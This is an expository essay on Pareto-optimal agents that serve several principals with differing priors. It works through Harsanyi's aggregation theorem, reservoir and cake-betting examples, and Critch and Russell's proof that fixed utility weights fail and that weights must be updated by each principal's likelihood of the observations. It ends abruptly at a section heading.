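# Pareto optimality for agents whose principals have different priors, and why fixed weights fail

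## What does it mean to serve several principals, and when are fixed weights enough?

A *principal* is a person or body that an *agent* acts for. Trustees, company boards and arbitrators often have several principals, who seldom want exactly the same things. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, state the problem in a way that covers both people and machines. Two or more individuals, companies or states consider obtaining an agent together, such as a robot, a corporation or software that a whole office controls. Before they commit, they want to know how much it will prioritize each one's interests.

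The standard way to serve several principals is to maximize a weighted sum of their utilities. The principals agree on a weight for each of them, and the agent picks whatever makes the weighted total largest. The economist John Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, gave the best-known argument for adding utilities in this way, which works when everybody involved assigns the same probabilities to events. Critch and Russell used a small example, in which two people disagree about the colour of a cake, to prove that fixed weights can fail when those probabilities differ. They also proved that the agent must then change the weights as it learns.

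### Utilities, priors and policies

Each principal has a *utility function*, which assigns a number to every outcome, and a *prior*, the probabilities the principal holds when the principals choose what the agent will do, before the agent has observed anything.

A person's utilities can be worked out from her preferences between gambles. *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) uses fruit as an example. Suppose someone likes bananas best and coconuts least, and we set the utility of a banana at 1 and of a coconut at 0. If she is indifferent between a strawberry for certain and a gamble with a 70% chance of a banana and a 30% chance of a coconut, then a strawberry has utility 0.7 for her. The *expected utility* of a gamble is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A person whose preferences meet a few axioms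 of consistency always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. The endpoints 0 and 1 are arbitrary, because we can stretch or shift the scale, as when converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, without changing any preferences.

A *policy* is a complete plan for what the agent does after each possible history of observations and actions, and it may use coin tosses. The principals choose the policy and the agent carries it out. Critch and Russell assume that all the principals know the policy and one another's priors. A policy can be judged *ex ante*, before the observations arrive, or *ex post*, after they have arrived.

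A policy is *Pareto-optimal* ex ante when no other policy is better for at least one principal and no worse for the rest, with each principal judging by its own utility function and prior. This is strong Pareto optimality, as Critch and Russell define it, and it is what "Pareto-optimal" means below unless qualified. Weak Pareto optimality requires only that no other policy is better for every principal. Suppose one of two principals already has the most it could get, and the policy wastes something the other would have liked, with no benefit to anybody. The policy is weakly Pareto-optimal because no alternative is better for both principals, but it is not strongly Pareto-optimal. A policy can be Pareto-optimal in both senses and still be unfair, for example by giving everything to one principal.

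### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi's theorem concerns a planner who ranks prospects for a whole group. The planner may be an official, or simply anyone who forms a moral judgement about what would be better for everybody. Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation Under Risk and Uncertainty*, give a modern statement, which comes to four premises when written out in full:

- Each individual ranks lotteries by expected utility. (A lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a probability attached to each.)
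- The planner also ranks lotteries by expected utility.
- Every individual and the planner use the same probabilities.
- The planner respects unanimity. If all individuals are indifferent between two lotteries, so is the planner; if at least one individual prefers lottery *p* to lottery *q* and nobody prefers *q* to *p*, the planner prefers *p*.

Then there are positive weights *a*₁, …, *a*ₙ and a constant *b* such that, for every lottery *p*,

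*W*(*p*) = *a*₁*U*₁(*p*) + … + *a*ₙ*U*ₙ(*p*) + *b*

where *U*₁(*p*) is the first individual's expected utility from the lottery, and so on, and *W*(*p*) is the planner's. One set of weights serves for every lottery there is. The premise about probabilities rarely appears on its own line, because it is already part of the definition of a lottery: the probabilities come with the object, and nobody is in a position to dispute them.

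The signs of the weights depend on which version of the unanimity premise the planner accepts. Pivato sets out the versions in *Weymark's Statement of Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem*. If the planner is only required to be indifferent between *p* and *q* whenever everyone is, the weighted sum follows, but some weights may be negative, so that the planner counts a person's gain as a loss. If the planner also ranks *p* at least as high as *q* whenever everyone does, the weights are zero or more. The full premise above makes them all positive. Harsanyi remarked in a note that ruling out negative weights takes one more postulate.

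Gustafsson and Kowalczyk prove, with almost no algebra, that the planner's values must add up. In their example, Ann likes apples, Bob likes strawberries, and both like coconuts least. A fair coin decides who gets what under one of two arrangements. In the "together" arrangement, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry, and tails gives them both coconuts. In the "apart" arrangement, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a coconut, and tails gives Ann a coconut and Bob a strawberry. Each person has an even chance of the fruit they like under either arrangement, so both are indifferent, and the planner must be too. The planner goes by expected utility, so if two coconuts have a value of zero, half the value of treating both people equals half the value of treating Ann alone plus half the value of treating Bob alone. The value of treating both is therefore the sum of the values of treating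 each alone. Treating Ann alone affects only Ann, so the planner's value for it must rise and fall in proportion to her utility, and her weight is the constant of proportionality.

This proof depends on Bob believing the coin is fair. He gets his strawberry on heads in the "together" arrangement and on tails in the "apart" one. If he thought the coin was biased towards heads, he would prefer "together", so the principals would no longer be unanimously indifferent and the proof's first step would fail.

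The theorem does not determine the size of the weights. In *A Welfarist Version of Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, d'Aspremont and Mongin (2018) point out that the weights may not be unique unless, for each individual, there is a pair of lotteries between which only that individual has a preference, and that equal weights require a further axiom of impartiality. A weight also means little until the utility scales are fixed, since multiplying Ann's utilities by ten and dividing her weight by ten leaves the planner's ranking unchanged. Following Amartya Sen, economists have argued for decades over whether such a sum counts as utilitarianism. That debate matters less for principals who are designing an agent, because they need a rule that ranks policies, and they can negotiate the weights.

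### The picture

Suppose a town and a growers' cooperative share a reservoir and hire a manager to run it. Each spring a survey of the mountain snow comes back high or low, and the manager then holds the water for the town, releases it to the growers, or splits it between them. Both principals put the chance of a high survey at 60%. In each pair of utilities below, the town's comes first.

| Survey | Hold | Share | Release |
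|---|---|---|---|
| High (60%) | 10, 4 | 8, 9 | 3, 10 |
| Low (40%) | 10, 0 | 5, 4 | 0, 7 |

Three actions after each of two survey results make nine policies. Take "share if high, hold if low". The town expects 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 10 = 8.8, and the growers expect 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 0 = 5.4. Plot this as a point, with the town's expected utility running across and the growers' running up, and do the same for the other eight policies. Five of the nine are Pareto-optimal:

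| If high | If low | Town expects | Growers expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | Hold | 10.0 | 2.4 |
| Share | Hold | 8.8 | 5.4 |
| Share | Share | 6.8 | 7.0 |
| Share | Release | 4.8 | 8.2 |
| Release | Release | 1.8 | 8.8 |

Each of the remaining four is worse for both principals than some policy in the table.

The manager can also toss a coin at the outset and follow one policy on heads and another on tails. A fair coin gives the point midway between the two policies, and biased coins give every other point on the straight line that joins them. The achievable points therefore fill a polygon without dents, an example of a *convex set*. Mixing policies this way can change which options are Pareto-optimal. The forum post *Complete Class* gives an example with three options worth (2, 2), (1, 10) and (10, 1), which can stand for the utilities of two people. Without coins, (2, 2) is Pareto-optimal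 because neither of the other options is better for both people, yet no weighted sum ever picks it. Once coins are available, (2, 2) is no longer Pareto-optimal, because a fair toss between (1, 10) and (10, 1) is worth (5.5, 5.5) on average.

Each pair of weights corresponds to a tilt of a ruler laid across the reservoir polygon. All points along the ruler's edge have the same weighted sum, and sliding the ruler towards the upper right raises that sum. The last point of the polygon that the ruler touches therefore has the highest weighted sum. Because the polygon has no dents, every point on its upper-right edge is among the last points touched for some tilt. If the weights sum to one, the ruler leaves the polygon at (8.8, 5.4) for any weight on the town between 4/9 and 5/7, including equal weights. At exactly 4/9, the ruler lies flat along the side between (8.8, 5.4) and (6.8, 7.0), so every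 mixture of those two policies does equally well and the weights do not single one out.

Critch and Russell use the name Polytope Lemma for the general result that a policy is Pareto-optimal if and only if it maximises a weighted sum of the principals' expected utilities for some weights of zero or more. This condition is slightly too weak, because a zero weight guarantees only weak Pareto optimality. Suppose all the weight is on the town, and the manager could hold the water with or without fouling the growers' wells. The town expects 10 either way, so both policies maximise the sum, even though the fouling harms the growers and helps no one. If every weight is positive, any policy that maximises the sum is strongly Pareto-optimal, and in a polygon every strongly Pareto-optimal point maximises the sum for some pair of positive weights.

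The lemma is closely related to Harsanyi's theorem but not the same. Harsanyi started from a planner who can rank all lotteries, and derived one set of weights for the whole ranking. In the polygon there is no such ranking. The principals settle on a single policy that none of them could improve on without making another worse off, and the weights come from where that policy lies on the polygon's edge.

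### Why the weights can stay put

Up to this point the weights have applied to whole policies, compared in advance. An agent that follows the *fixed-weight rule* does something that sounds different. It waits for the survey, and then maximises the same weighted sum of the principals' expected utilities as they stand after the news. With shared beliefs the two procedures come to the same thing. Write *w* for the town's weight and 1 − *w* for the growers'. The weighted sum for a whole policy is

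0.6 × [*w* × town's utility if high + (1 − *w*) × growers' utility if high]
+ 0.4 × [*w* × town's utility if low + (1 − *w*) × growers' utility if low]

The manager's action after a high survey affects only the "if high" bracket. The 0.6 in front multiplies both the town's utility and the growers' utility, so it doesn't affect which action is best. With equal weights, sharing scores 8.5 after a high survey, while holding scores 7 and releasing 6.5. After a low survey, holding scores 5 and the other two actions score 4.5 and 3.5. The manager therefore shares after a high survey and holds after a low one, which is the same policy that was best under equal weights before the survey.

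Fixed weights are still enough after a longer run of observations if the principals share a prior. These principals assign the same probability to any particular history, and once it has happened they still agree about the chances of whatever might come next. Critch and Russell use this agreement to obtain Harsanyi's formula as a special case of their theorem. The probability of the observations is a common coefficient for both principals, so it drops out.

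Moving the weights anyway can do real damage. Suppose the manager favours the town by 0.8 to 0.2 after a high survey and the growers by the same margin after a low one. The manager then holds if high and releases if low, and the town expects 6.0 and the growers 5.2. Had the manager simply shared the water every year, they would have expected 6.8 and 7.0. (A small enough shift would have altered no decision and done no harm.)

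So where does the assumption of shared beliefs come in? Let the town go on believing that a high survey has a 60% chance, while the growers put it at 30%. The polygon survives this. Each principal works out its expected utility from its own prior, coin tosses still fill in the straight lines, and a Pareto-optimal policy still maximises some weighted sum as judged in advance. The cancellation does not survive. The part of the sum that concerns a high survey is now

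*w* × 0.6 × town's utility if high + (1 − *w*) × 0.3 × growers' utility if high

and the town's term carries twice the probability that the growers' term does. An agent that goes on using *w* and 1 − *w* after the survey is maximising a different quantity from the one that made the policy Pareto-optimal.

Mongin and Pivato also trace the weakness of Harsanyi's theorem to differences of belief. If everyone has the same probabilities, these factor out and leave a weighted sum of utilities in each state of the world, but this factoring fails when both probabilities and utilities differ. The additive formula is otherwise fairly robust. Kurata and Nakamura (2026), in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, still derive weighted sums when people are unsure of their own tastes and each has a set of utility functions. Differences of belief are much harder to accommodate. Nakamura (2025),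 in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, shows that even when people have only vague probabilities, a planner who respects unanimity must ignore somebody unless there is one probability distribution that all of them find most plausible.

### Two questions to keep apart

An agent with fixed weights achieves ex ante Pareto optimality when its principals share the same beliefs and all the weights are positive, but it can fail to when their beliefs differ.

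Whether the principals should want ex ante Pareto optimality is a question about values that no calculation can settle. It is easy to overlook when the principals share beliefs. Mongin and Pivato explain that a planner can then respect unanimous preferences ex ante and also judge by how people fare ex post without contradiction, but that the two standards can conflict once people have their own probabilities. A policy may then have everyone's approval only because each principal expects events that the others think unlikely. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk mention several philosophers who accept the Pareto principle for certain outcomes but reject it for uncertain prospects. Someone with that view can accept the proof against fixed weights and still see no reason to give them up.

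## How does a difference in belief defeat every fixed weighting?

A bet is the simplest case in which two people each expect to gain from a difference in belief. In Critch and Russell's example, Alice and Bob disagree about whether Michael Jackson was born in 1958 or 1959. Neither would base an important decision on the answer, but they might still bet $100 on it and ask a friend to settle the bet. The friend is then their agent, and the birth year determines who gets the money.

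Suppose the friend follows the fixed-weight rule, with a weight of *r* on Alice's utility and 1 − *r* on Bob's, and $100 is worth the same to both. Then no value of *r* gives the friend a reason to settle the bet as Alice and Bob intended. If *r* is above one half, the weighted sum is always higher when Alice has the money, so the friend pays Alice whichever year is right. If *r* is below one half, the friend always pays Bob. If *r* is exactly one half, the sum is the same whoever gets the money, so the friend has no reason to pay the winner rather than the loser.

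### The cake

Critch and Russell's main example is also a bet, but Alice and Bob can share. They own a robot that can give a whole cake to Alice, give it all to Bob, or split it in half between them. Each of them values no cake at 0, half a cake at 20 and a whole cake at 30, and neither cares about its colour. The cake will be either red or green. Alice is 90% sure that it will be red, Bob is 90% sure that it will be green, and the robot sees the cake before it acts.

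The example comes from an earlier paper, Critch (2017), *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, in which Alice and Bob disagree about the tint the robot's sensors will register. The numbers and argument are the same.

With three possible actions for each of two colours, there are nine policies. Each cell below gives Alice's expected utility under her prior, then Bob's under his.

| | If green: all to Alice | If green: split | If green: all to Bob |
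|---|---|---|---|
| **If red: all to Alice** | 30, 0 | 29, 18 | 27, 27 |
| **If red: split** | 21, 2 | 20, 20 | 18, 29 |
| **If red: all to Bob** | 3, 3 | 2, 21 | 0, 30 |

The policy in the top right corner is the bet, in which Alice takes the whole cake if it is red and Bob takes it if it is green. Alice expects 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 0 = 27, and Bob also expects 27. Splitting the cake whatever its colour gives each of them 20.

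The five policies in the top row and the right-hand column are Pareto-optimal. The even split is not, because both Alice and Bob prefer the bet.

In the three policies on the diagonal from the top left to the bottom right, the robot does the same thing whatever the colour. Apart from ties, these are the only policies the fixed-weight rule can produce.

### The proof

Critch and Russell's Proposition 1 states that no agent that maximises a fixed weighted sum after seeing the cake can carry out the bet, and that every such agent leaves at least one principal with less than the 27 the bet offers.

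Once the robot has seen the cake, nobody is uncertain about anything that affects their utility. The three actions therefore have the same scores after red as after green:

- All to Alice: 30*r*
- Split: 20*r* + 20(1 − *r*) = 20
- All to Bob: 30(1 − *r*)

Splitting scores 20 whatever the weight. Giving Alice everything scores more than 20 only if *r* is above 2/3, and giving Bob everything scores more than 20 only if *r* is below 1/3. That leaves five cases:

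| Weight on Alice (*r*) | What the robot does | Alice expects | Bob expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | Gives Bob everything | 0 | 30 |
| Exactly 1/3 | Splits or gives Bob everything | 0 to 20 | 20 to 30 |
| Between 1/3 and 2/3 | Splits | 20 | 20 |
| Exactly 2/3 | Splits or gives Alice everything | 20 to 30 | 0 to 20 |
| Above 2/3 | Gives Alice everything | 30 | 0 |

In every row, at least one person expects 20 or less, which proves the proposition.

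The proposition is consistent with some fixed weightings being good for one principal. If Alice's weight is between 1/3 and 2/3, both principals expect 7 less than they would from the bet. If it is above 2/3, Alice gets the whole cake and does better than she would from the bet. That policy is Pareto-optimal, although Critch remarks that two nations would hardly agree to one like it. Leaving ties aside, a robot with fixed weights must therefore either give one person everything or pass up a gain that both wanted.

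*Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (Desai, Critch and Russell, 2018) explains the failure in words. Before the agent acts, each principal judges its policy by their own beliefs, so a policy that favours one or the other depending on what the agent observes can appeal to both. The fixed-weight rule is applied only after the observation, when Alice and Bob agree that the cake is red, and the weighted sum does not take into account that Alice expected this and Bob did not.

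Weighted sums can still pick out the bet if the robot uses them to compare whole policies before it sees the cake's colour. With equal weights, the bet scores 27 and the even split 20. The bet has the highest score for any weight on Alice between 2/11 and 9/11. But suppose the robot plans to follow the bet, sees a red cake, and applies equal weights again. Giving Alice everything now scores 15 and splitting scores 20, so the robot abandons the plan. To keep to the plan, the robot must shift weight towards whoever predicted the colour, as Critch and Russell's main theorem requires.

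### Ties

The fixed-weight rule allows either action when two tie for the highest score, and the robot could choose between them by colour. Critch and Russell therefore had to check that no tie would let the robot carry out the bet while obeying the rule.

At *r* = 1/3, splitting the cake and giving it all to Bob both score 20. Let *q*(red) be the probability that the robot gives Bob everything when the cake is red, and *q*(green) the probability that it does so when the cake is green. Otherwise it splits the cake. Alice then expects

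0.9 × 20 × (1 − *q*(red)) + 0.1 × 20 × (1 − *q*(green)) = 20 − 18*q*(red) − 2*q*(green)

This is never more than 20, so Alice always does worse than the 27 she expects from the bet. The published proof, like Critch's earlier paper, mistakenly states that Alice reaches 20 when both values of *q* are 1. In that case Bob always gets the whole cake and Alice expects 0. She reaches 20 when both values are 0. The proposition still holds because the proof only needs the upper limit of 20, which is correct. At *r* = 2/3 the same argument applies with Alice and Bob exchanged.

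A tie would allow the bet only if giving everything to Alice and giving everything to Bob shared the top score. They score the same only at *r* = 1/2, where each scores 15 but splitting scores 20. The trivia bet has no third option with a higher score, so with equal weights the friend could pay either the winner or the loser without breaking the rule.

Some ties in the cake example allow a Pareto-optimal policy that depends on colour. At *r* = 2/3, the robot may give Alice everything if the cake is red and split it if it is green, which is worth 29 to Alice and 18 to Bob. But it may also split a red cake and give Alice all of a green one, which is worth only 21 to Alice and 2 to Bob. The two policies score equally under the rule, although Alice and Bob both much prefer the first. To get it reliably, they would have to give the robot a separate instruction about colour.

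### Would a single belief help?

Alice and Bob could try to solve the problem by replacing their two conflicting priors with a single one. For instance, they could tell the robot to use the average of their probabilities, which makes red and green equally likely.

To carry out the bet, the robot must give Alice the whole cake when it is red, which requires *r* to be at least 2/3, and give Bob the whole cake when it is green, which requires *r* to be at most 1/3. No single weight *r* satisfies both conditions. The probability of red doesn't affect either condition, because neither person's utility depends on colour.

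Comparing whole policies in advance makes no difference once the robot has a single belief, for the same reason as with the reservoir. With equal weights, the bet scores 15 and the even split scores 20, whatever probability the robot gives to red. (If the pooled belief ruled out one colour completely, the robot could do anything on that colour without changing the score, which is just another tie.)

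If Alice and Bob shared a belief, they also wouldn't both want to bet. If both gave red a probability of *m*, Alice would expect 30*m* from the bet and Bob 30(1 − *m*). Alice would prefer the bet to the split only if *m* were above 2/3, and Bob only if *m* were below 1/3. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, make the same observation about a bet on the price of oil and count it against such bets. Economists also have general impossibility theorems about pooling beliefs, but the cake example doesn't depend on them.

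### How much disagreement does it take?

Critch and Russell consider only the case of 90% against 10%. Their utilities also let us calculate what happens when people disagree less, but the calculations from here on are not in their paper.

Suppose Alice assigns probability *p* to red and Bob assigns probability *p* to green. Each expects 30*p* from the bet and 20 from splitting the cake, so the bet is better only if *p* is above 2/3. At *p* = 0.6, the bet is worth 18 to each of them, so both prefer the split.

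Fixed weights do less harm when the disagreement is small. At *p* = 0.6 the even split is Pareto-optimal, and a robot with equal weights delivers it. Some other Pareto-optimal policies remain hard to reach. Giving Alice the whole cake if it is red and splitting it if it is green is worth 26 to Alice and 12 to Bob. A robot with *r* = 2/3 that ignored colour could also give Alice 26, by giving her the whole cake with 60% probability and splitting it otherwise, but Bob would then expect only 8.

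Alice and Bob can both gain from a bet even if they are not equally confident. Suppose Alice is still 90% sure of red, but Bob is only 60% sure of green. The original bet is worth 27 to Alice, but Bob turns it down because it is worth only 18 to him, less than the 20 he gets from splitting the cake. Alice can offer him better terms. If the cake is green, Bob gets all of it. If it is red, a fair coin decides whether Alice gets all of it or they split it. Alice expects 0.9 × 25 = 22.5 and Bob expects 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 10 = 22, so both do better than by always splitting.

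The general test multiplies Alice's odds of red against green, which are 9 in this case, by Bob's odds of green against red, which are 1.5. If the product exceeds 4, some bet of this kind is better than the even split for both. The product here is 13.5, while with a common prior it is always 1.

The threshold of 4 comes from the utilities. Someone who already has half a cake gains 10 by winning the other half and loses 20 by giving up their own, so each person needs odds of better than 2 to 1 to bet half a cake against half a cake. Multiplying the two people's odds gives 2 × 2 = 4. If the stakes are uneven, one person's higher odds can make up for the other's lower odds.

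### Why dislike of risk limits betting

Alice and Bob are *risk-averse*. Each prefers half a cake for certain, worth 20, to an even chance of a whole cake or nothing, worth 15, so they accept a bet only if it offers enough to make up for the risk.

Gilboa and colleagues describe Ann and Bill, who have a dollar each and value a second dollar as much as the first. Ann thinks the probability that oil will cost more than $100 a barrel in a year's time is 2/3, and Bill thinks it is 1/3. They bet everything they have. Ann gets both dollars if the price is above $100 and Bill gets both if it isn't, so each expects about $1.33 instead of $1. Alice and Bob would be indifferent between betting the cake and splitting it if each gave their own colour a probability of 2/3.

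However, the robot is reluctant to bet on small disagreements partly because its choice of actions is limited. Ghirardato and Siniscalchi (2018), in *Risk Sharing in the Small and in the Large*, start from the well-known result that risk-averse people who maximise expected utility and share a fixed total will take on individual risk if and only if their beliefs differ. Under this result, any disagreement is enough to make people bet if they are free to make small bets, but the robot can only move half a cake at a time.

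Suppose instead that the robot can cut the cake anywhere, and that a share *x* of the cake is worth 50*x* − 20*x*². This curve gives the same values as before for no cake, half a cake and a whole one. Alice and Bob can now agree that whoever's colour comes up gets somewhat more than half. The best bet of this kind depends on how strongly they disagree:

| Probability each gives to their own colour | Share if their colour comes up | Each expects from this bet | Each expects from betting the whole cake |
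|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 20 | 15 |
| 51% | 51.5% | 20.0045 | 15.3 |
| 60% | 65% | 20.45 | 18 |
| 70% | 80% | 21.8 | 21 |
| 90% | 100% | 27 | 27 |

Risk aversion now limits the size of the bet but doesn't rule it out. At 51% they move very little cake and gain almost nothing. At 5/6 or above they bet all the cake.

Fixed weights fail more widely when the cake can be cut anywhere. If *r* is between 1/6 and 5/6, the fixed-weight rule gives Alice a share of 1.5*r* − 0.25 whatever the colour of the cake, and there are no ties. Both people then get some cake, but both could expect more if the robot gave one of them a slightly larger share when the cake is red and the other a slightly larger share when it is green. This is true however slightly their beliefs differ. If *r* is outside that range, one person gets the whole cake.

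Ghirardato and Siniscalchi show that this connection between betting and disagreement holds even if people don't dislike every risk. Roughly, it is enough that a person whose share is certain turns down every bet that is exactly fair by their own beliefs. The same person might still welcome a gamble when their position is already risky.

People bet less than the standard result predicts. Billot, Chateauneuf and colleagues (1999), in *Sharing Beliefs*, find this hard to explain, and they examine people who have a range of probabilities and judge each option by the worst one. Suppose Alice thinks the chance of red is between 50% and 90%, and Bob thinks it is between 10% and 50%. Alice judges the original bet as if red had a 50% chance, so it is worth 15 to her and she prefers the split. Bob also judges it at 50% and prefers the split. Smaller bets fail too, because both ranges include 50%.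 Billot and colleagues prove that, for people who judge this way, avoiding bets is Pareto-optimal if and only if their ranges share at least one probability.

People can also bet when they agree about the probabilities. *Betting Under Common Beliefs* (Beissner, Boonen and Ghossoub, 2026) shows that a bet can be Pareto-optimal if one person distorts the shared probabilities when making decisions, for example by giving too much weight to extreme gains and losses. Critch and Russell's principals have precise priors and maximise expected utility, so their bet on the colour of a cake comes from the difference in their priors.

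## What must a Pareto-optimal agent do instead?

A robot that settles the bet on the cake favours Alice after red and Bob after green. Critch and Russell prove that Pareto-optimal agents in general have to shift their priorities like this when their principals gave different probabilities to what the agents have observed, and they work out by how much. This result, which they call the Pareto-optimal control theorem, also covers agents that act repeatedly and agents that never learn for certain what is going on around them.

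### The problem as each principal sees it

Critch and Russell describe each principal's view as a *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP, the standard model of an agent that acts on incomplete information. The world is always in some state, which the agent may be unable to see. At every step the agent receives an observation that depends on the state and then takes an action. The world moves to a new state that depends on the old one and on the action. After a set number of steps the process stops. A POMDP consists of:

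- the possible states, actions and observations, and the number of steps
- the probability of each starting state, of each observation in a given state, and of each next state after a given state and action
- the utility of every possible sequence of states

The probabilities are the principal's prior. In the reservoir example, the state includes the snow actually on the mountain, and the survey is only an observation of it. The cake example is much simpler. It has one observation, which reveals everything, and one action.

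Each principal's utility depends on the whole sequence of states. Critch and Russell don't require it to be a sum of rewards from each step, as it is in many models of this kind, so a principal may care about something that a sum doesn't capture, such as whether the reservoir ever runs dry.

The two principals' POMDPs must have the same actions, observations and number of steps, so that any policy for one is also a policy for the other. Everything else may differ, even the list of states. For example, the town might explain the inflow by snow depth and the growers by ocean temperatures. The manager doesn't have to translate between the two accounts, because a policy refers only to observations and actions.

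The theorem also requires three assumptions about the agent and its principals. One is that the agent has full memory, so its action can depend on everything it has observed and done. A manager who forgot the survey result would have to take the same action whether it was high or low.

Another is that the agent can mix policies, as the reservoir manager could by tossing a coin at the start. Critch imagines that the agent uses a random number to pick a policy before it receives any observations, and then never switches.

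Finally, the principals know the policy and one another's priors, and still disagree. For example, Alice has taken into account that Bob is 90% sure of green, and she remains 90% sure of red.

### A coin that nobody tosses

The proof starts from the Polytope Lemma, which generalises the ruler method used on the reservoir polygon. A Pareto-optimal policy maximises a weighted sum of the principals' expected utilities, each calculated from that principal's own prior. Let the *starting weights* be *w* for Alice and 1 − *w* for Bob.

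Critch and Russell then reinterpret the weights as probabilities. Imagine a coin that comes up "Alice" with probability *w* and "Bob" with probability 1 − *w*. If it comes up "Alice", the world works as Alice believes and the agent's score is Alice's utility. If it comes up "Bob", the world works as Bob believes and the score is Bob's utility. The agent never sees how the coin landed. (This coin is separate from the random number that the agent uses to mix policies. The agent really generates that number, but the coin is imaginary.)

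The agent now faces a single POMDP with a single utility function. Its expected score from any policy is

*w* × Alice's expected utility + (1 − *w*) × Bob's expected utility

which is exactly the weighted sum in the Polytope Lemma. A policy is therefore Pareto-optimal for Alice and Bob if and only if, for some starting weights, it is the best policy for this one imaginary problem. Critch and Russell call this the Mixture Lemma. (When they define the combined problem in their appendix, they multiply the probability of every observation by the coin's probability, which counts the coin again at each step. The slip doesn't affect the theorem, and Desai and colleagues give a definition without it.)

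With one problem instead of two, we can use an existing solution from the theory of planning. Richard Bellman's principle of optimality, from the 1950s, gives a way to find the best policy for a single decision-maker. We first find the best action at the last step after each possible history. We then go back one step, find the best action there given what the agent will do at the last step, and continue to the beginning. At each point the agent needs to consider only the history that has occurred and what can still follow from it, not what it would have done had events gone differently. Critch notes that the principle can explain why sunk costs should not influence a decision.

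In the imaginary problem, then, the agent should take whichever action has the highest expected score given its history. That expected score depends on how likely it now is that the coin came up "Alice":

chance of "Alice" now × Alice's expected utility from the action
+ chance of "Bob" now × Bob's expected utility from the action

By Bayes' rule, the chance of "Alice" is now proportional to *w* times the probability that Alice's prior gave to the observations so far, and the chance of "Bob" is proportional to (1 − *w*) times the probability that Bob's prior gave to them. Dividing both products by their total turns them into chances that sum to one. The agent can skip this step because the total is the same for every action, so it doesn't affect the choice.

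This gives the theorem. After each history *h*, made up of observations *o* and actions *a*, a Pareto-optimal agent chooses the next action *x* to maximise

*w*₁ × P₁(*o* | do *a*) × E₁(*U*₁ | *h*, *x*) + *w*₂ × P₂(*o* | do *a*) × E₂(*U*₂ | *h*, *x*)

Here *w*₁ and *w*₂ are the starting weights, P₁ and P₂ are probabilities under the two principals' priors, and E₁ and E₂ are their expectations given the history and the proposed action. Each additional principal adds a term of the same form. The "do" notation comes from Judea Pearl's work on causation. P₁(*o* | do *a*) is the probability the first principal gives to the observations if the agent takes those actions, whatever its reasons for taking them. The agent's own choices therefore never count as evidence for one principal's prior over the other's.

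The "only if" half of the theorem is slightly too strong as Critch and Russell state it, because it requires the formula to hold after every history, including histories the policy never produces. Suppose the robot could sell the cake unseen and then decide who gets the money, but its policy is never to sell. The policy might still include an instruction to burn the money after a sale. That instruction violates the formula but leaves Alice and Bob no worse off, because the sale never happens. So a Pareto-optimal policy has to satisfy the formula only after histories that can occur under that policy.

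### Two instructions

Critch and Russell conclude from the formula that the agent must judge how well an action serves each principal by that principal's own beliefs, and that it must multiply each principal's starting weight by the probability that principal's prior assigned to the observations.

The cake example doesn't show the need to use each principal's own beliefs, because nothing that matters is uncertain once the robot has seen the colour. The need is clearer for a reservoir manager who has seen the survey but doesn't know whether the summer will be dry. Releasing water now is worth 10 to the growers if the summer is dry and 2 if it is wet. The growers put the chance of a dry summer at 50%, so they expect 6. The town puts it at 10%, which would make the release worth only 2.8 to the growers. The release is worth nothing to the town. Holding the water is worth 3 to the town and nothing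 to the growers.

Suppose the town has predicted past surveys better, so its weight has risen to 0.6 and the growers' has fallen to 0.4. If the manager judges the growers' benefit by the growers' own beliefs, releasing the water scores 0.4 × 6 = 2.4 and holding it scores 0.6 × 3 = 1.8, so the manager releases it. With the town's beliefs instead, releasing would score only 1.12 and the manager would hold. The theorem requires the manager to release. The town's better record increases its weight, but the manager must still judge the growers' benefit by the growers' forecast. Each principal's forecast should take account of the observations so far.

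To see how the weights move, it is easiest to work with odds. Divide Alice's weight by Bob's, and do the same with the probabilities they gave to the observations, which gives the likelihood ratio. Then

current odds = starting odds × likelihood ratio

Only the ratio between Alice's and Bob's probabilities for the observations matters. If Alice gave the observations a probability of one in a thousand and Bob gave them one in two thousand, Alice's odds double even though both predicted badly.

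The principals agree on the starting weights when they choose the policy, and these weights never change. To get the *current weights*, the agent multiplies each principal's starting weight by the probability that principal assigned to everything observed so far, then rescales the results to sum to one. The agent can also update the current weights one observation at a time, using the probability each principal assigned to the latest observation given the earlier ones. It must not multiply the current weights by the probability of the whole history, because that would count the earlier observations twice.

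In this sense, a Pareto-optimal agent is as committed to a fixed weighting as Harsanyi's planner. Its current weights must change so that it keeps following the policy that was best under that fixed weighting.

If the principals have the same prior, the likelihood ratio is always 1, the current weights never change, and the formula reduces to Harsanyi's rule. The weights also keep their starting values if the principals disagree only about things that the agent's observations give no information about, because the principals then assign the same probability to every history and the likelihood ratio is still 1. In that case, the agent must still judge each principal's benefit by that principal's own beliefs.

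### The reservoir with different priors

Suppose again that the town puts the chance of a high survey at 60% and the growers put it at 30%, with the same utilities as before and equal starting weights. After a high survey, the likelihood ratio is 0.6 to 0.3, so the town's current weight rises to 2/3. After a low survey, the ratio is 0.4 to 0.7, so the town's current weight falls to 4/11.

| Survey | Town's current weight | Hold scores | Share scores | Release scores |
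|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 2/3 | 8.00 | 8.33 | 5.33 |
| Low | 4/11 | 3.64 | 4.36 | 4.45 |

The manager shares the water after a high survey and releases it after a low one. Under their own priors, the town expects 4.8 and the growers expect 7.6. With fixed equal weights, the manager would share after a high survey but hold after a low one. The town would then expect 8.8 and the growers 2.7.

Another policy gives the town just as much as the fixed weights do and the growers slightly more. At the outset, the manager picks at random between two plans. With 60% probability, the manager holds after a high survey and shares after a low one. Otherwise, the manager always holds. The town still expects 8.8, and the growers now expect 2.88. This mixture satisfies the theorem with a starting weight of 7/12 on the town. The gain is small because the disagreement is mild and the manager has only three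 actions.

### The efficient corners of the cake

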